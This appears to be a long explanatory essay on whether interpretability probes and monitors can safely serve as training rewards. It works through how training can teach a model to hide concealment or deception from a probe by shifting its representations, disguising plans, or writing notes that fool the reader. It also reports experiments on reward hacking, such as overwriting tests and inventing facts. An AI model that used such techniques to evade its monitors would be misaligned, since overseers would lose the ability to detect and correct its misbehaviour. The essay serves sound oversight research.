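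Readouts seem most informative when nothing in the text would bring the concept to mind. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers. Its readout at the word "I" contained "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", but the readout of an otherwise similar model did not. However, these words were already common in the readouts of an earlier version, which had trained on documents about cheating but had not yet been rewarded for cheating through reinforcement learning. The words might therefore reflect what the model had read as much as what it intended to do.

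### Alarms about rare thoughts

Suppose developers solve all of this well enough to have a reader that catches 95% of plans to conceal and wrongly flags only 1% of other thoughts. The assistant plans to conceal something once in every 1,000 thoughts. Out of 100,000 thoughts, 100 are plans to conceal, and the reader flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. The share of alarms that are correct is

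$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9%. More than ten innocent thoughts receive a penalty for each guilty one.

This doesn't necessarily spoil the incentive. With the earlier penalty of 5, an honest thought loses 0.05 on average, while a plan to conceal still loses 3.75. If the false alarms are random, they act as a small penalty on all thinking, and training averages them out.

The false alarms probably won't fall at random, because innocent thoughts that resemble guilty ones are the most likely to trigger the reader. Suppose that 1,500 of the 100,000 thoughts are checks for fraud by suppliers and that all 999 false alarms fall on these. Each check then has a 67% chance of a penalty and loses 3.33 on average. The assistant would learn to stop looking for fraud, even though the reader's overall false-alarm rate was still 1%.

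Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more real plans. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same 95% detection rate, the reader could flag only about one innocent thought in 1,050. For 90% to be correct, it could flag only about one in 9,500. Adding a second reader and penalizing only the thoughts that both flag could reach 90%, if the second reader were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent. But two readers that both flag thoughts about investigating fraud as fraud will make many of the same errors. If the second reader also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, only about 15% of the joint alarms would be correct.

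Developers would also have trouble verifying such low error rates. To be 95% confident that the reader flags fewer than one innocent thought in 9,500, they would need to test it on about 28,500 innocent thoughts without a false alarm. The test thoughts would have to come from fraud checks, stories and everything else the assistant does, in realistic proportions, and somebody would have to know that they were innocent.

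The problem also gets worse as the reward succeeds. If training causes the agent to plan concealment one-tenth as often and the reader's error rates stay the same, fewer than 1% of the reader's alarms will be correct.

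## What training does to the reader

Suppose the developers of the accounting assistant have a reader that catches nearly every plan to conceal a payment and rarely flags an innocent thought. They measured that accuracy on the network before training. Once the reader's output counts towards the reward, training can raise the reward by making the assistant conceal less or by making it conceal in a form that the reader misses.

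Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website in 2022. He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

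Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned the objection into a rule. An AI produces an output X by a method M, and people examine M with a technique T. Under his rule, developers may train on X but never on M or T, because they use T to find out whether the AI is misbehaving. If he is right, when developers break the rule, the reward stops discouraging concealment and they can no longer see that it has stopped.

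Mowshowitz was responding to work at OpenAI by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), who penalized a model when its written reasoning showed it was cheating on programming tasks. A little of this training improved the model, but with more, the model learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked harmless.

The argument resumed in February 2026, when Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an essay on using interpretability to guide what models learn, and critics invoked Mowshowitz's rule. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that "using model internals in training" covers several different methods. Developers can add a probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training lowers by following its gradient, and let the gradient pass through the probe. Or they can add the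 score to a reward, in which case no gradient passes through the probe. Nanda worries much more about the first method.

### Reader in the loss, reader in the reward

The difference shows up in the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the network's weights $\theta$. Let $\tau$ be everything the assistant reads, writes and does in one episode, and let $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability of that episode. Training tries to raise the average reward

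$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau,\theta)] = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau,\theta).$$

The reward depends on $\theta$ as well as on $\tau$ because the same weights produce the activations that the reader examines. Since $\theta$ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two sums. Replacing $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns them back into averages:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla \log \pi] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla R].$$

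Schulman and colleagues proved a much more general version in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015). The left-hand term, which we can call the selection term, makes episodes that turned out well more likely. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes the other term, the pathwise term, as the direct influence of the weights on the result through differentiable paths.

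The selection term uses the reward only as a number. If the probe returns 0.9 for an episode, training makes that episode less likely, just as it would if a person had typed in 0.9. The pathwise term needs the slope of the probe itself. With the penalty $-\lambda g(h)$, it is the average of

$$-\lambda\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\, \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta},$$

which tells every weight how to move so that the same text gets a lower score. Putting the reader in the loss keeps this term. Ordinary reinforcement learning for language models treats the reward as a fixed number and drops it, so it doesn't follow the full gradient of $J$. For this purpose, that is an advantage.

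A network with two activations shows what the pathwise term can do. Suppose $h_1 + h_2$ sets how much the assistant conceals, and its task goes best when the sum is 1, because the owner likes a clean summary. The reader sees only $h_1$. Training lowers the loss

$$L = (h_1 + h_2 - 1)^2 + 0.2\,\max(h_1, 0),$$

where the squared part stands for the task and the rest is the penalty. The assistant starts at $(1, 0)$, so the reader's score is 1.

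At that point the task part is flat and only the penalty has a slope. With a step size of 0.25, $h_1$ falls to 0.95. The sum is now slightly too small for the task, so in the next step the task part raises both activations by 0.025 while the penalty lowers $h_1$ by 0.05. From then on, each step lowers $h_1$ by a net 0.025 and raises $h_2$ by 0.025. After about 40 steps $h_1$ reaches zero, the penalty vanishes, and $h_2$ rises the rest of the way to 1. The state has moved from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The assistant still conceals as much as it did at the start, but the reader's score is now 0.

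Real training adjusts weights rather than activations, but the shortcut is still there. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (williawa, March 2026) points out that a behaviour such as cheating may involve circuits all over the network, while a linear probe measures a single direction. It is far easier for gradient descent to rotate the representation slightly than to rebuild the circuits.

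The outcome also depends on the task. Without the squared part, concealment would bring no benefit, so the penalty would push $h_1$ to zero, $h_2$ would stay at zero, and the assistant would stop concealing. Nanda makes the more general point that the reader has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well, but if an honest way exists, the reader only has to be harder to break than the honest way is to learn.

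### Selecting among samples

Now suppose the developers use the same reader only as a reward. A language model's weights and the text so far determine its activations, so at any moment in training every sample of the same concealing summary has the state $(1, 0)$ and gets the same penalty. No sample has the state $(0, 1)$, so the reward can't favour that state, but it can make the concealing summary less likely.

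The blogger williawa is optimistic because training against an accurate probe should reinforce honesty much more than evasion. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and the probe flags 16 of them as cheating. Almost all of the other 16 are honest, and only a few are cheating that the probe missed. If 99% of the variation in the score comes from cheating and 1% from the probe's errors, and both are equally easy to learn, the amount of cheating should change far faster than the probe's error rate.

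The argument is good for the start of training but weaker later. Once most of the cheating is gone, the probe's errors make up a larger share of the remaining variation. The selection term also changes the weights that produce the activations, so an update meant to change the text may also change the representation. Researchers have measured this kind of representation drift even in training without a probe.

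The assistant can also evade the reader through what it writes. Suppose it sometimes writes in its notes that the second payment is really a deposit on next month's order, and its later activations then look less like concealment. Training will favour those notes because they are part of the episode being rewarded. The assistant thus learns to write notes that lead to activations the reader passes, without any tampering with the probe or the representation.

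A commenter on Nanda's post expected reinforcement learning to do more damage than training through the probe. He guessed that training on a particular probe's slope would most likely teach the model to defeat only that probe, whereas evasion learned from a reward might work against many probes. Nanda answered that nobody knows and that researchers should find out. The derivation doesn't answer the question either, since it gives the direction of each update but not how the results generalize.

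### Separate beliefs and desires

Byrnes accepts the objection for language models. He writes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that training them this way in any straightforward form is almost certainly a very bad idea. The exception would be if interpretability were thorough enough to catch every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks the brain avoids the most obvious form of the problem, because it keeps beliefs and desires apart and updates them differently.

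A person can expect rain without wanting it, or want sunshine without expecting it. In Byrnes's simplified model, the belief side produces a thought and the desire side gives it a score. If $b$ is the thought, written as a list of activations, and $v$ is a list of learned weights, the score is $V = v \cdot b$. One can write the two kinds of learning as

$$\Delta \phi = -\alpha\, \nabla_\phi E, \qquad \Delta v = \beta\,(R - V)\, b,$$

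where $\phi$ stands for the weights that produce beliefs, $E$ is the error in predicting what the senses will report, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates. The reader examines $b$, and its output goes into $R$. But $R$ appears only in the rule for $v$. No gradient from the reward reaches $\phi$, so none directly degrades what the reader examines. Byrnes's phrase for this is that the loop doesn't close.

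Suppose this kind of assistant represents a plan to conceal as $(1, 0)$. Each penalty lowers $v_1$ until the assistant assigns the plan a low value, but the plan is still represented as $(1, 0)$. Turning it into $(0, 1)$ would require changing $\phi$, and prediction errors give no reason to do that. The separation therefore goes further than dropping the pathwise term. In a language model trained with a probe in the reward, the selection term still changes the weights that produce the activations, whereas here it changes only the weights that score them.

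In the comments, williawa ranks four arrangements by how much misbehaviour they remove relative to the damage they do to interpretability. Letting the gradient run through the probe ranks last. Using the probe only as a reward is better, and reading a frozen copy of the model is better still, although a reward from a frozen copy depends only on the text. Byrnes's separation ranks first, but williawa thinks it would be hard to achieve in a system built from a pretrained language model.

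One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested instead that human compassion might last because the brain's reader is very robust, since an accurate sense of what others feel is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that the reader isn't that robust even in people. Even if usefulness keeps a person's model of others' feelings accurate, that model can stop triggering the reward.

His example is the social behaviour of many autistic adults. He thinks that innate reactions to things like eye contact can be overwhelming, and that some people learn from early childhood to direct their attention so as to avoid triggering them. They still understand that somebody is angry, but without the usual snap reaction. This account of autism is his own, and he says his other examples may be less controversial. As an argument about learning, it shows how desires can affect what the reader receives without changing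 any beliefs. An assistant that dislikes thoughts of concealment might likewise stop looking at the ledger on days when it suspects a double payment.

### Three plans

A few days after posting his reply, Byrnes added a correction following a discussion with Rhys Gould. Suppose the belief side already contains two plans for deceiving, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. Prediction would not create the plan that avoids the alarm or push the agent towards it. But if the agent happened to follow that plan, the reward would train it to do so more often.

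Suppose detected deception earns −1, honesty earns 0.5 and undetected deception earns 1. If the agent never tries undetected deception, the selection term can't reinforce it, even though it would earn the most. Of the other two plans, honesty earns more, so the selection term favors it.

Suppose undetected deception occurs by accident once in a thousand attempts. In a rough model of learning, each round of training multiplies a plan's frequency, relative to the others, by 1.1 for every point of reward and divides it by 1.1 for every point lost.

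| Rounds of training | Detected deception | Honesty | Undetected deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 97.8% | 2.1% |
| 130 | under 0.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

After 50 rounds of training, total deception has fallen from 50% to about 2%, but undetected deception has become about twenty times as common. By round 200, almost everything the agent does is undetected deception. The reader's alarms have nearly stopped by round 50 and become even rarer after that, so a developer who watched only the alarms would have no reason to stop training at round 50.

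Byrnes notes that an agent may reach the undetected plan gradually if a partly disguised deception earns slightly more than an obvious one. Suppose disguise ranges from 0 to 1 and deception earns $-1 + 2d$ at disguise level $d$. Raising $d$ from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the reward from −0.2 to 0, so training favours the better disguise. Honesty earns 0.5, however, so deception earns more than honesty only once $d$ passes 0.75. The agent might give up deception before then, which is more likely if an honest plan is easy to find or if the agent learns disguise slowly.

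Byrnes still considers the arrangement much less obviously doomed than the same training on a language model, because the reward can't directly change how the agent's beliefs are structured. His argument is strongest for an agent that finds plans by trial and error. A capable planner with an accurate world-model may know that it has a reader and roughly what triggers it, and could then search for a plan the reader won't detect, rather than finding one by chance. It might learn about the reader simply by learning to predict the world, since the reader affects what happens to it.

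An agent that searches for a way to fool a probe might not find one. As williawa concedes, the argument for using probes as rewards probably fails against a superintelligence reasoning about how to subvert them. But he asks readers to imagine a scanner that detects their own lies with 99.9% accuracy, even lies they barely admit to themselves. Knowing the scanner exists would not tell them how to think a lie without setting it off.

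### Routing the reward

Neural networks of the present kind have no separate set of weights for desires. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested creating one with gradient routing, a method that controls which parts of a network learn from which data. Developers would apply updates from the reader's reward only to the weights responsible for desires:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(m \odot \nabla J),$$

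where $m$ contains a 1 for each of those weights and a 0 for every other weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

The commenter himself raised the main difficulties. Such weights may not exist, and creating them may reduce performance. Developers might have to impose the structure during pretraining, or they might be able to find it afterwards. Even with a clean division, training might still work against the reader indirectly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described some success with a related problem, confining dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and dangerous applications) to modules of a language model that developers can switch on and off. That method separates one subject from another, but separating what a model believes about payments from what it wants to do about them is a different task, because almost every answer involves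 both.

Developers can already use a crude safeguard. If the reader examines layer 20, they can freeze layers 1 to 20 and train only the later ones. The same text will then produce the same activations at layer 20 throughout training. But the early layers now act just like a frozen copy, and the assistant can still lower the reader's score by choosing different words. It can also do its concealing in layers 21 and above.

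### Updating the reader

Developers might instead let the representation move and retrain the probe to track it. In the two-activation network, a probe retrained after the move to $(0, 1)$ will put its weight on $h_2$ and detect concealment again, provided somebody can supply correct labels. If developers add the new probe to the loss, though, training can again lower the loss by moving the concept elsewhere.

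Nanda expects that retraining the probe regularly, say every 100 steps, would make the method work better but also make it more dangerous. Training against a frozen probe creates pressure against only one direction, so developers can probably train a new probe after training ends. Regular retraining extends that pressure to any representation that a probe can find.

By the end of that process, the network might represent concealment by giving two activations the same sign, $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, and honesty by giving them opposite signs, $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. No straight line separates the two groups, so no linear probe on these activations can tell them apart, although a more flexible reader could.

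A commenter disputed Nanda's reasoning, arguing that if a network has responded to one probe by shifting its representation in a way that a fresh linear probe can follow, this suggests it will do the same next time and is little evidence about whether it will eventually become unreadable. Nanda replied that each round adds pressure against being readable at all. His reply is persuasive about the direction of the pressure, but it doesn't establish how strong the pressure is, and developers would need to know how many rounds a network can go through before probes can no longer read it.

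The same commenter prefers to rebuild the probe continuously and backpropagate through the rebuilding. Developers would keep one set of examples in which the model tells the truth and another in which it lies, and compute the probe from the activations those examples currently produce. Shifting the representation should then achieve nothing, because the probe shifts with it. He compares this to how people can't stop feeling bad about a friend's suffering by telling themselves that she is fine.

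The two-activation network supports part of this. Let the probe be the average state during lies minus the average state during honesty, and let honesty be $(0, 0)$. A lie with state $(h_1, h_2)$ then scores $h_1^2 + h_2^2$. The score is 1 at both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the old trick of moving the lie to the other activation doesn't lower it. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, the assistant conceals just as much but the score is only 0.5. If a hundred activations share the work equally, the score is 0.01. A probe that adjusted its threshold to the scores would still detect the lie, but a penalty on the raw score would have taught the network to spread its lies across many activations.

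The commenter acknowledges that a network might still encode the distinction nonlinearly across several layers, though he doubts that training would often produce such an encoding. A second problem is that the probe tracks how the network represents the staged lies used as examples. If the network learns to represent its own concealment differently, the probe will still detect staged lies accurately but miss the real ones.

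### A reader held back

Instead of protecting the reader in the reward, developers can keep another reader out of training and use it only to check the result. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, reports a calculation by Matt MacDermott that shows how much this can matter. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned AI. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, but a network can easily learn to get around it. If the developer adds the test to the loss, every AI learns to pass, and the chance that the result is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer leaves the test out of training and discards any AI that fails, the chance for an AI that passes is

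$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5.$$

Only 18% of the AIs pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes. If that AI also passed a second held-back test with the same accuracy and independent errors, the chance that it is aligned would rise to 90%. If the second test was wrong about exactly the same AIs as the first, the chance would stay at 50%.

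In practice, it matters how independent different readers' errors are. Two probes fit to the same examples of staged deception are likely to miss the same things. Nanda points out that interpretability includes several techniques, so if training defeats linear probes, nonlinear probes and models that answer questions about activations might still work. Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, was less confident. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning behind it, and then the activations behind that reasoning. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no deeper level left to check, and the obvious alternative explanation is that the misbehaviour is now hidden.

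A held-back reader also loses some of its independence every time somebody acts on its result. Mowshowitz quotes a joke by the researcher known as davidad about the children's book characters Frog and Toad. Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that blocks gradients and says there will be no optimization pressure on it. Toad replies that there is still selection pressure, and Frog agrees. In MacDermott's example, half of the AIs that pass are misaligned ones that the test can't catch. The more often a developer discards AIs and tries again with the same test, the more chances such AIs have to get through.

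A commenter on williawa's post described a gentler way to use a reader's output. Developers watch the reader's score for cheating during training and stop when it rises. They find the tasks that the model has just learned to cheat on, fix those and any others with the same flaw, and resume training from a version of the model saved before the cheating began. The reader's output never enters the reward, so the model isn't rewarded for hiding its cheating from the reader. The model could still learn a form of cheating that the reader misses, but only because the tasks happened to reward it. Baker and colleagues saw a slight risk in this kind of repair too, because fixing only the flaws that a monitor finds leaves the others in place, but they had found no evidence of this effect.

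### The order of training

Other proposals limit when developers use a reader as a reward. One commenter, crediting Herbie Bradley, argued that a held-back test loses its value as a model learns everything that would help it pass, so developers should train on the test at the end, when it has little value left. But williawa argued that they should do so near the beginning, because good desires might persist once a model has them and a less capable model is worse at evasion.

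A stricter rule would allow training against the reader only once, at the end, with no training for skills afterwards. The table of the three plans shows why. Suppose developers stop after 50 rounds, when the agent deceives about 2% of the time, and then train it without the penalty on a task that rewards deception. Detected and undetected deception will grow back at the same rate, so about 96% of what grows back will be undetected. Before any training against the reader, the alarm would have caught nearly all deception.

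Stopping training for good avoids that problem, but the agent after round 50 is still harder to check than the one at the start. Developers could keep the version from before the final stage and run their safety tests on it. Stopping for good has an obvious drawback, since companies keep improving their models. It also rules out agents that keep learning after release, which is how Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to work.

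### The argument over whether to try

One commenter told Nanda that the complaint about Goodfire concerned a company planning to sell this kind of training to the leading AI developers, rather than research. The commenter thought interpretability should serve as an independent test of those developers' models. Nanda doubted that Goodfire had such a plan. He also thought that adding internal readings to the training of the largest models would be so much trouble that companies would do it only for a large benefit. Another commenter said the work would take him a few days at most.

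Nanda mainly argues that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. He sees no fundamental reason to accept behaviour as a stand-in but forbid activations, and some things may be much easier to specify using activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew somebody was watching. He adds that the test set critics want to protect may not be very useful yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

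Schoen thought this put the burden of proof the wrong way round. He expects companies to assume that a method doesn't cause models to hide things, and to use it whenever it helps, unless somebody has already shown otherwise. Nanda replied that demonstrating such hiding would be easy, and that he would probably assign the project to a student. But a demonstration would persuade companies only if the interpretability methods at risk were clearly useful, as written reasoning was because anyone can read it.

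*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively recommends training on several different detectors at once and keeping others out of training. A model may easily evade one detector, but evading detectors of its output, written reasoning and activations together may be harder than behaving well. The post also favours responding to misbehaviour with something more specific than a penalty, such as repairing the faulty task, or having a judge describe what went wrong and training the model on the principle it broke. The advice about detectors is sound as long as their errors differ, and the post lists how to measure that as an open question. By mid-2026, much of the debate was about conditions like this rather than whether to ban training against monitors outright.

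Following Mowshowitz's rule would not fully protect the overseers either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training on outputs alone can make written reasoning less revealing in two ways. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

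The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in January 2026 that developers prefer not to train written reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. Companies trying to follow such a policy have broken it by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), two technical errors exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 to the training signal, and one went unnoticed for a long time.

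Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined a similar mistake by OpenAI. A grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model revealed a bad goal in 0.1% of its episodes and the grader penalized it whenever it saw this. The penalty would affect only 15 episodes in every million, and the model could learn to leave out those thoughts and nothing else. OpenAI's overall measure of how well it can monitor the reasoning would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

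## Experiments with language models

In February 2026, the same month its essay revived the argument over Mowshowitz's rule, Goodfire published *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false statements in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. A strong model with web search can check such statements, but checking every one in every training sample is expensive. The probes learned to imitate that checker at a small fraction of the price.

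One probe marks which words in an answer belong to a single checkable claim, and another estimates whether the claim is false. If the claim is probably false, the model receives it again in a separate context, chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response. A third probe estimates the probability that a retraction properly withdraws the false claim, and a fourth does the same for corrections. The original Gemma reads the text and scores it for legibility and for staying on topic. The reward is the relevant probability multiplied by these scores.

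The headline result, a 58% reduction in false claims, compares the original model alone with the trained model plus its probes, using the best of 32 attempted repairs each time. Only 10 of the 58 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 come from inserting the repairs into the answer as the model writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 come from the repairs themselves. The same probes and inserted repairs reduced the original model's false claims by roughly 31% without any training of the model.

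The 10-point improvement is still interesting because it appeared in the model's ordinary answers, although the reward scored only repairs. Those answers contained almost as many checkable claims as before training (63.4 on average, against 63.6), so the model didn't improve by claiming less. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, although it lost two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, and that using the checker instead would have cost about $344,000. The same checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled the data for the probes and performed the final evaluation, so any systematic mistakes it makes could inflate the result. The researchers also audited its labels by hand.

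### Whose features

During training, the model wrote a correction, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processed the text, and the reward probes took the copy's activations as input. Because the copy is frozen, the text alone determines the reward, which makes it outcome-based. The reward does not depend on whether the model being trained represents its correction as a guess or as a certainty.

Prasad and colleagues chose the frozen copy to make the probes harder to evade. They think it worked because learning to repair false claims was easier than learning to fool the probes, and they accept that more training might change this. They also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations when choosing among 32 repairs, and the success rates were essentially the same. This result, from a single run, is some evidence that the probes were still usable after 360 steps of training.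 It is weaker evidence about using probes that read the model being trained, because this training did not reward the model for changing how a probe would score its own activations.

The experiment does give a reason to read activations, because they contained information about the quality of a repair that was missing from Gemma's written ratings. The researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 repairs for each false claim, then picked the best one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Picking by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

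### Confidence as the reward

Other researchers have rewarded a signal from the live model, its confidence in its own answer. They call this reinforcement learning from internal feedback, and its attraction is that nobody has to know the right answer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty. For an answer $o$ to a question $q$, it is

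$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL measures how far apart the two are. With a vocabulary of four words, a model that gives one word 70% and the others 10% each scores about 0.43. A model that gives one word 97% and the others 1% each scores about 2.08. The score is the same whether or not the favoured word is correct.

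Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model wrote seven answers to each problem, and training reinforced those with above-average self-certainty. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correct answers. GSM8K and MATH500 in the table test mathematics, and LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval test programming.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
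|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The model trained with a reward that used no answer key did nearly as well on mathematics as the model trained with one that did. It did better on programming, though neither model had been trained on programming with either reward. The reward without an answer key is thought-based, but only in the same limited sense as the bonus for improbable answers that Dai and colleagues used.

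Zhao and colleagues also tried computing self-certainty from a frozen copy of the model. Around step 100, the model being trained learned to raise the copy's score without solving the problems any better. Its answers suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed, while training with the live score stayed stable. This complicates the case for frozen readers. Training can't alter a frozen copy's representations, but because the copy never changes, a model that learns what text raises its score can keep exploiting it. When the researchers put live self-certainty directly into the loss, training collapsed too, as critics of backpropagating through a reader would expect.

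Later work casts doubt on the stability of the live score. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several base models, which have learned only to predict text, on the same 7,500 problems, using self-certainty and two related measures as rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level, and some runs broke down completely. One model that specialized in mathematics kept improving. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little or got worse.

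They explain both results by entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that all three rewards reduce it. A base model starts with high entropy and often fails to give its answer in the requested form, so reducing entropy helps. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and only a little from better reasoning. As training went on, words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders, became rarer. An instruction-tuned model already has low entropy, so it has little to gain.

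The two papers used the same training problems and both tested Qwen2.5-3B, so the choice of model or data can't fully explain why one reports stable training and the other decline. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that continued training on average self-certainty can raise confidence while accuracy falls. Its method compares the certainty of each answer with that of other answers at several points in the text, and rewards the answer only if enough of these comparisons favour it. The paper reports that this preserves accuracy better.

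Rewarding confidence and rewarding unfamiliar answers can both help. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that exploration methods usually reward uncertainty, but they reward confidence and get better reasoning. One of them, Deepak Pathak, devised the curiosity reward, which an agent receives when its predictions fail. *ConfClip* (2025) keeps an external check by multiplying a reward for correctness by the model's confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A correct answer that would otherwise earn 1 earns 0.9 if that mean is 0.9, and 0.6 if it is 0.6. Dai and colleagues instead gave correct answers a larger bonus when they were unfamiliar. Both signals seem to adjust how widely the model searches rather than measure what it believes about mathematics.

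Rewarding confidence would be a poor way to make the accounting assistant honest. If the assistant is unsure whether it paid an invoice twice, it can get more reward by becoming sure that it didn't. Before training, its confident answers are more likely to be correct, so the reward works at first, but training on confidence weakens that correlation.

A more specific internal signal might last longer. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict, before a model starts its answer, whether the answer will be correct. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer. When they set 1% to zero in one of the early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average, while zeroing the same number at random made almost no difference. Zeroing the selected activations in one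 layer left factual recall largely intact. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and use the probe's readings to choose between lines of reasoning, not to train the model. The probe measures something like a value function, whose forecast of success needn't reflect whether the model is being honest.

### Penalties from probes and judges

The fullest test of a reader on a live model is Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the task instead of doing what its designers wanted. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with such flaws, without telling the model to cheat or preparing it to do so:

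| Task | What earns reward | The flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code that passes tests | The model can replace the tests with its own |
| Medical advice | Agreeing with a physician's answer | Half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess |
| Short biographies | Detail, accuracy and good writing | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

Wong and colleagues ran each set-up ten times, each time with a different random seed, which mainly changes the order of the training problems. The model wrote no chain of thought. They compared a probe on the model's own activations, trained on examples of deception, flattery or fabrication from other settings, with a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which judged the text. Only the probe made the reward depend on what the model was thinking. Whenever a monitor flagged a response, the model lost as much reward as a correct answer earned.

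On the programming task, most runs learned the exploit anyway. With the judge, the model ended up slightly better at programming than before training, but far worse than a model trained on a version of the task without the flaw. With the probe, it ended up slightly worse than before training.

Some of this failure doesn't require any evasion. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing its tests, and a flag costs 3. Let $s$ be the share of honest attempts that succeed, $d$ the share of exploits that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags. An exploit then earns $3.5 - 3d$ on average and an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s - 3f$, so honesty pays better only if

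$$d - f > 1 - s.$$

The model was solving about 35% of problems when exploits took off, so the difference had to exceed 65 percentage points. Wong and colleagues report these rates for the real monitors on a test set, and the rates for the simulated monitors follow from their design:

| Monitor | Exploits caught | False alarms | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 51% | 9.6% | 41.4 |
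| Qwen3 235B judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 63.8 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 80 |

By this estimate, the probe would have been too weak to remove the incentive to use the exploit even if its accuracy had never changed. The judge was also too weak, since the exploit earned slightly more reward than honesty even before the judge lost any accuracy.

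The simulated monitors used the true label for each response, but with some labels reversed at random. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real probe and judge, even where the real monitors were more accurate before training. At 70%, the exploit should still have increased the model's reward, so the size of the penalty can't fully explain this result. Random errors also give the model no pattern to learn, because they don't recur on the same kind of response as a real monitor's mistakes do. A monitor's initial accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

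### Measured drift

A probe can fail because the model writes things that the probe always misjudged, or because the model's activations change. Wong and colleagues separated the two by running the probe twice on the same response, once on the trained model's activations and once on those of the original model. Representation drift is the difference,

$$g(h_{\text{trained}}) - g(h_{\text{original}}),$$

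where $g$ ranges from 0 to 1. A negative value means that the same text looks more innocent to the probe than it did before training.

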